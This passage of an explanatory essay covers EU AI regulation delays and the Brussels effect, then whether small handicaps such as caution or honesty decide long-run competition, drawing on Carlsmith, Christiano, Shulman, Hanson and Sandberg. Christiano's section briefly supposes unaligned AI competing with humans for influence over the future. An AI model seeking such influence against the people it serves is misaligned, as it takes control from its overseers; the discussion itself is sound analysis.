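|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
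| Google's AI summaries of search results | May 2024 | March 2025 | 10 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |

The AI Act was probably not the main cause of these delays, since its rules for general-purpose models didn't begin to apply until August 2025. Meta's dispute with regulators was mostly about training on Europeans' posts, a data protection question. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology companies to open their products to competitors. Apple's release schedule supports this explanation, because Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on Macs, which that law didn't cover, months before they could use it on iPhones.

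Meta has gone further with some of its downloadable models. The licence for the image-reading models in its Llama 4 family, released in April 2025, gives no rights to people who live in the EU or companies based there. A European company that wants to build on such a model has to use another supplier's. It can choose from several, including those of the French developer Mistral and Chinese developers, so the damage depends on how much worse these are.

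A steady delay of five months keeps European users five months behind. The loss is bigger for companies that compete directly with American ones.

### Threats to leave

Documented cases of AI companies or data centres leaving the EU because of the AI Act are hard to find, though warnings that they will leave are common. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned law. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI has since opened offices in Dublin, Paris, Brussels and Munich. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI but kept offering its assistant in Europe.

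Moving a data centre would do little to avoid the Act, because the law applies where the product is used. Data centre builders worry more about electricity prices, grid connections and building permits, which differ a great deal within Europe. In February 2025, six months after the Act became law, France announced €109 billion of planned private investment in AI, much of it for data centres. Companies have reasons to exaggerate such plans, just as they do threats to leave, and some of the money may never arrive.

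In 2018, shortly before the European data protection law took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users out of its reach. Until then, users outside North America had a contract with Facebook's Irish subsidiary. Facebook switched those in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America to a contract with its American parent company, which it could do without closing any offices. European users stayed with the Irish company, since changing their contract would not have removed their protection.

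The threat of losing business can weaken a law even if no company leaves. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone important parts of the AI Act for two years, citing competitiveness. That November, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It also proposed delaying the rules for AI inside products such as medical devices until August 2028. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on those dates. The Commission had also dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI.

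Fear of losing business was only part of the reason. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and the rules would have been hard to enforce without them. The American government was also pressing the EU to loosen its technology laws. Still, counting only departures would miss this kind of change, in which a government relaxes its rules to keep companies that might never have left.

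### How a large market exports its rules

Strict rules can also spread to countries that haven't adopted them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the *Brussels effect* in 2012 and expanded on the argument in a 2020 book of the same name. A company that must meet EU standards for its European customers may find it simpler to meet them everywhere. When the EU required a common charging socket for phones, for example, Apple changed the iPhone's socket worldwide. Foreign governments may then copy the law, often with support from their own exporters, who already comply.

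Bradford gives five conditions. The market must be large enough that companies won't give it up, and its government must have the expertise and power to enforce its rules. The government must also want strict rules, since companies build to the strictest standard they face. The other two conditions concern what the rules apply to.

For strict rules to hold, their target must be unable to move away. Consumers rarely move abroad to buy a different phone, but money moves easily. Steven Umlauf's 1993 study found that when Sweden doubled its tax on share trading in 1986, 60% of the trading in the most active Swedish shares moved to London. European ports could impose standards on foreign ships because the cargo had to reach European customers, just as the EU can regulate phones because the buyers are in Europe.

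Finally, making separate versions for different markets must be too expensive or difficult for the company. This condition often fails for software. After 2018, Microsoft offered the main European privacy rights to its customers worldwide, while Facebook wrote separate contracts. Some American newspapers, including the *Los Angeles Times*, blocked European readers, who brought in too little advertising revenue to justify the cost of compliance.

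An AI developer can switch off a feature in Europe, write a different licence for European users or show a warning label only to them. Training a separate version of a frontier model for Europe is harder, because each training run is enormously expensive. If EU law requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or document how it was trained, the developer does the work once and customers elsewhere benefit too. Rules about how a model is built are therefore more likely to spread beyond the EU than rules about how people use it.

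The effect also depends on the EU's share of the world market, which slower growth would reduce. The EU produces about a sixth of world output. If it grew by 0.02 log points a year less than the rest of the world, its share would fall to about a tenth after thirty years. The EU market would then be worth less to a foreign developer relative to the cost of complying, and more developers might decide not to sell there.

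## Whether a small permanent handicap decides the very long run

If the EU kept growing more slowly than the rest of the world, its share would keep falling after those thirty years. In the simple share model, even a tiny growth gap eventually leaves the slower actor with almost nothing. A gap of 0.001 a year, too small for most studies of firms to detect, would reduce a share from 50% to 27% in a thousand years and to 1% in about 4,600. Some philosophers and economists therefore worry that any value that puts its holders at a disadvantage, such as honesty or kindness, will eventually disappear. But the model produces that result only if growth compounds forever, which is probably impossible.

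### How much growth is left

Suppose two actors start equal and caution costs one of them a fixed fraction h of its growth rate. When the rival has grown M-fold, the cautious actor's share odds are

odds = M^(−h)

In the formula, the cautious actor's share depends on how much growth is possible before technology matures or resources run out, not on how long that growth takes. According to Forethought, less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so capturing all of it might allow output to grow a billionfold. If the rival grows by 2% a year and the cautious actor by 1.98%, a handicap of 1%, the rival needs a little over a thousand years to grow that much. The cautious actor then has 45% of their combined output. With a handicap of 10%, it has 11%.

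Once the rival stops growing, the cautious actor can catch up if it has access to similar resources, but Davidson points out that it may not. Suppose a country has 90% of world output only because its technology is temporarily ahead. Other countries will eventually reach the same technology and close the gap. But if the leader has meanwhile claimed 90% of the solar system's energy and materials, its lead becomes permanent because the others have to share the remaining 10%.

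In that example, the leader's share of the new resources only matches its share of output. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could claim more than 90% of the solar system. Moving first might give it a large advantage, but other countries could foresee the result and resist. One commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that Earth has enough room for growth that an accelerating economy could become dominant without going to space.

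### Handicaps that come from values

In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said he expects human workers to become uncompetitive once AI can do all their work, but he doesn't think this alone would defeat human values. People could rely on AI to earn money for them and defend them, just as parents who aren't good at fighting can hire a guard to protect their children.

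Aligning that AI has a cost, which may fall as the technology matures, as in Cotton-Barratt's safety tax functions. Carlsmith asks what would happen if the cost fell to zero. Some values would still be a disadvantage because of their content. An AI that must never lie has fewer ways to win than one that may, even if both do exactly what their owners want. He lists several possible handicaps:

- Moral rules may forbid lying, stealing or breaking promises.
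- The most competitive methods may involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which only some actors mind.
- People with good values may have to protect frail biological humans, whom an enemy can threaten.
- An actor that wants its successors to share its values has to spend resources on preventing change.
- Other values may be easier to persuade people of.
- Actors that stop to consider whether they are making a mistake may lose to those that don't.

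Carlsmith distinguishes these handicaps from races that leave everyone worse off. Suppose two civilizations each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second, empty one. Each burns some of its resources to send more colonists, and they divide the new galaxy in proportion to the amounts burned. If both want to own as much as possible at the end, each burns half of its holdings in equilibrium. Each then has a quarter of the old galaxy and half of the new one, or 0.75 galaxies in total. If they had agreed to burn nothing and split the new galaxy evenly, each would have one galaxy's worth. Because both would gain from such an agreement, Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that advanced civilizations could find a way to make and keep one.

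He is more worried about "locust-like" agents, which want only to expand and consume as fast as possible. In the same contest, a locust-like civilization burns everything it has. The other civilization's best response is to burn about 41% of its holdings, which leaves it with 0.59 galaxies. The locusts still take 71% of the new galaxy. They would gain nothing from an agreement to burn less, because burning resources to expand is what they want to do.

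Nobody knows whether such agents will exist. Carlsmith admits he chose the hardest competitor to deal with. But he thinks competition could gradually produce similar agents, since one that comes to value growth for its own sake may gain an advantage over one that values growth only as a means to other things.

### Copying the winning strategy

Many of these handicaps would disappear if good actors could behave just like their rivals until the competition was over. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a comparable strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence, which includes money, computing power and anything else useful for almost any purpose. Under this assumption, if humans controlled 99% of the world's resources and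 unaligned AI controlled 1%, humans could hope to decide how to use about 99% of the future's resources.

The name comes from a proof in game theory. In some symmetrical games, an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a guaranteed win in such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the second player's winning strategy.

Carlsmith gives the example of a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, competing with an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both should gather resources in the same way. They differ only in what they make with the resources at the end.

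The assumption works best for actors who care only about that final use. It fails for the cautious invoice firm, which can't copy its rival's practice of paying without review and still be cautious. A developer that refuses to risk a catastrophe has the same problem. Willingness to take risks can also help in negotiations, since a threat to destroy everything is more believable from someone who would lose little by carrying it out.

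Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, raised other objections in comments on Christiano's post. One was that people may care less than an AI does about the distant future, and so invest less. Christiano had argued that this would give the AI a one-time advantage without changing how they compete afterwards, which growth models would call a level effect. Dai answered that even a one-time loss could be a large part of everything the future might have contained.

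Dai also argued that an AI that defers to its users will repeat their mistakes, and that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano replied that users could give the AI broad instructions, such as to make money and keep them in control of it, and let it work out how. He was more worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

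### The weight of good intentions

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, applied similar reasoning to space in a 2012 blog post. He imagined two civilizations that begin to colonize an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead happy, interesting lives, while the Locusts only want to spread. Both send probes that land near a star, build more probes from local materials, and send those on to other stars.

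Any such probe needs a guiding AI, star maps and a vast library of technical knowledge. Shulman estimated that instructions to produce happy lives later might add only a billionth to this data and slow the probe by only a trillionth. At that rate, when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind them. Chance differences, such as the gaps between stars or collisions with meteorites, would matter far more.

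The Eudaimonians can do this because they postpone nearly all of their spending on happiness until they have claimed as much territory as they can. Their probes could even carry a simple instruction to obey later orders, so the civilization could launch them before deciding what to do with the universe. This would require great patience, which may be easier to program into probes than to find in people.

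Shulman saw that even a handicap of one trillionth would be too much in an endless universe, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones and take nearly everything. But the universe's expansion is carrying distant galaxies away, so colonists can reach only those within some billions of light-years, and competition stops once they have claimed these. Computers can also copy instructions far more accurately than living things copy genes, which makes it less likely that some of the Eudaimonians' probes will gradually turn into Locusts.

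### Burning the cosmic commons

The economist Robin Hanson is less hopeful about what competition would leave. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over empty stars, so each star belongs to whoever arrives first. Colonists land, spend s years building up their resources, and then launch probes that fly a distance x at speed v. The frontier moves at an average speed of

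w = x / (s + x/v)

If any colonists can go faster without dying out, their descendants eventually make up the frontier, whatever the other colonists prefer. The frontier therefore speeds up until, on average, only one probe from each star survives to found another colony. Colonists can use up most of a star system's resources to replace themselves just once.

Suppose each hop is 10 light-years, probes fly at half the speed of light, and colonists spend 20 years at each stop. The frontier then moves at a quarter of the speed of light. Colonists who spend one extra year enjoying each new home advance 2.4% more slowly, a far greater handicap than Shulman's trillionth. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson similarly expects colonists to become outnumbered if they travel too slowly or linger too long. To avoid this, the Eudaimonians would have to postpone their enjoyment.

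Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, doubts that colonists would waste much of the universe. Hanson's selection effect needs many generations of short hops for faster colonists to pull ahead, but there are few generations if probes can fly directly to distant galaxies. Sandberg calculates that the mass of one solar system, perfectly converted into probes and energy, could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes toward each of about 10²² stars at 96% of the speed of light, which would use only a tiny fraction of the resources those probes could reach.

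Burning more would also buy little extra speed. If a civilization turns a fraction f of its available mass into probes and the rest into energy to launch them, their speed is

v = c · √(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. Going from 98% to 99% of light speed means launching 29% fewer probes. Sandberg does find cases in which heavy spending makes sense. For example, two rivals at the same speed limit might each launch huge numbers of extra probes in the hope that one arrives first.

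### A 1% difference in speed

Colonists who spread outward at a fixed speed can't keep growing exponentially. As *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) notes, every colonist takes up space. The volume within reach grows with the cube of speed multiplied by time:

V = (4π/3) · (v · t)³

A civilization's territory is proportional to the cube of its expansion speed, so one that expands 1% faster always has 1.01³, or about 1.03, times as much territory as a slower one. Whatever their speeds, both territories grow by a fraction 3/t a year, where t is the number of years since expansion began. That is 0.3% a year after a thousand years and 0.0003% after a million. A lasting difference in speed therefore leaves the slower civilization with a fixed proportion less territory but the same percentage growth rate, provided each civilization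 has its own region to expand into.

The result can be completely different if the two civilizations compete for the same stars. Suppose the slower civilization expands at 50% of the speed of light and the faster one at 50.5%, both for 10 billion years. The table ignores the expansion of the universe and assumes that the slower civilization can't stop its rival's probes from flying through its territory.

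| Who gets the territory | Distance between starting points | Slower civilization's share |
|---|---|---|
| Each has its own region | So far apart that they never meet | 49.3% |
| First to arrive keeps it | 1 billion light-years | 48% |
| First to arrive keeps it | 10 light-years | About 10⁻²¹ |
| First to arrive keeps it | Same place | Only what it held at the start |

If two civilizations start 10 light-years apart and the slower one has a 1% handicap, the faster one surrounds it after about 2,000 years and confines it to a pocket about 1,000 light-years across. With Shulman's handicap of a trillionth, the faster civilization would have to travel about 10 trillion light-years to surround the slower one. Reachable space is far smaller than that, so the slower civilization would keep almost half of it.

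If arriving first gave no lasting claim, a 1% difference in speed would matter much less. Two civilizations that started in the same place could divide each galaxy by treaty or fight over it. The slower one would reach a galaxy 5 billion light-years away 99 million years after the faster one, but its share would depend on its bargaining power and weapons.

Starting late can set a group back as much as travelling slowly. If two groups leave the same planet at the same speed, but one first spends a year considering the risks, that group arrives everywhere a year after the other. It can make up for the delay if it uses the time to build a faster probe. By Sandberg's formula, a speed gain of one part in a billion justifies a year's wait on a billion-light-year journey at nearly the speed of light.

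A weaker group can also overtake a stronger one by gathering resources nearby before it goes further. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends probes to a destination 200 light-years away, and they arrive after 240 years. The weaker group's probes would take 361 years. But if it first collects resources from neighbouring stars for 7 to 40 years, it can send faster probes and arrive first, in the best case after 214 years. The stronger group could prevent this by claiming those neighbouring stars first.

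### Can the first arrival keep its territory?

Sandberg assumes owners can protect what they claim. A defender about to lose a star system could destroy its resources, leaving the invader with fewer resources than the invasion used. This wouldn't deter an attacker who wants destruction for its own sake.

Distance also helps the defender. A laser beam from the nearest large galaxy takes about 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit a star or planet, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that keeps changing course. A fast projectile can steer toward such a target, but defenders who see it coming can push it off course with far less energy than the attacker used to launch it. An invasion fleet has to slow down before landing, and its engines would be visible for a very long time.

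This reasoning extends known physics to machines nobody has built. The most efficient structures might be hard to move and therefore easy to hit, and an undiscovered weapon could change the balance. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space warfare favours defenders at about 80%, and so estimated that leaving locust-like agents unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value.

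That estimate depends on good actors arriving first in most places. Strong defences would protect a slow civilization's territory, but they would also prevent it from ever taking the galaxies its rivals had already claimed.

### Limiting the competition

Carlsmith's remedy for locust-like agents is to stop anyone from creating them or keep them from growing powerful. That could mean enforced limits on space colonization, reproduction, new technology or military power. He finds the idea frightening and compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children so they could not overthrow him.

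A government strong enough to enforce such limits might become a tyranny, or end discovery and experiment. It would also have to control its own factions and foresee new kinds of competition for a very long time. A civilization weakened by the limits could still lose to power-seeking aliens, though Carlsmith suspects none are close enough to matter.

Carlsmith also thinks a world of power-seekers might be less bleak than it sounds. They would need great intelligence to build spaceships and solve new problems, and any agent that can reflect on itself may be conscious. Competition has already produced human friendship and cooperation. But people cooperate mainly with others of similar power, and they have treated weaker animals much worse. He concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable control over competition, despite the dangers.

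Hanson distrusts that solution. In a later blog post, he argues that competition, including war and capitalism, has driven most human progress, even when people regarded it as evil. He thinks today's shared values are changing quickly and making societies less able to survive, so a world government that suppressed competition to protect those values would be a mistake. He thinks people who want to preserve something unusual, such as open inquiry, should make it part of a culture that competes well.

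Hanson (2008) does not think that competition must decide everything, however. He writes that our descendants' behaviour in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Sandberg's work suggests that this era would end once settlers had spread too far apart to enforce agreements, so they would need to set good ground rules while they can still reach one another.
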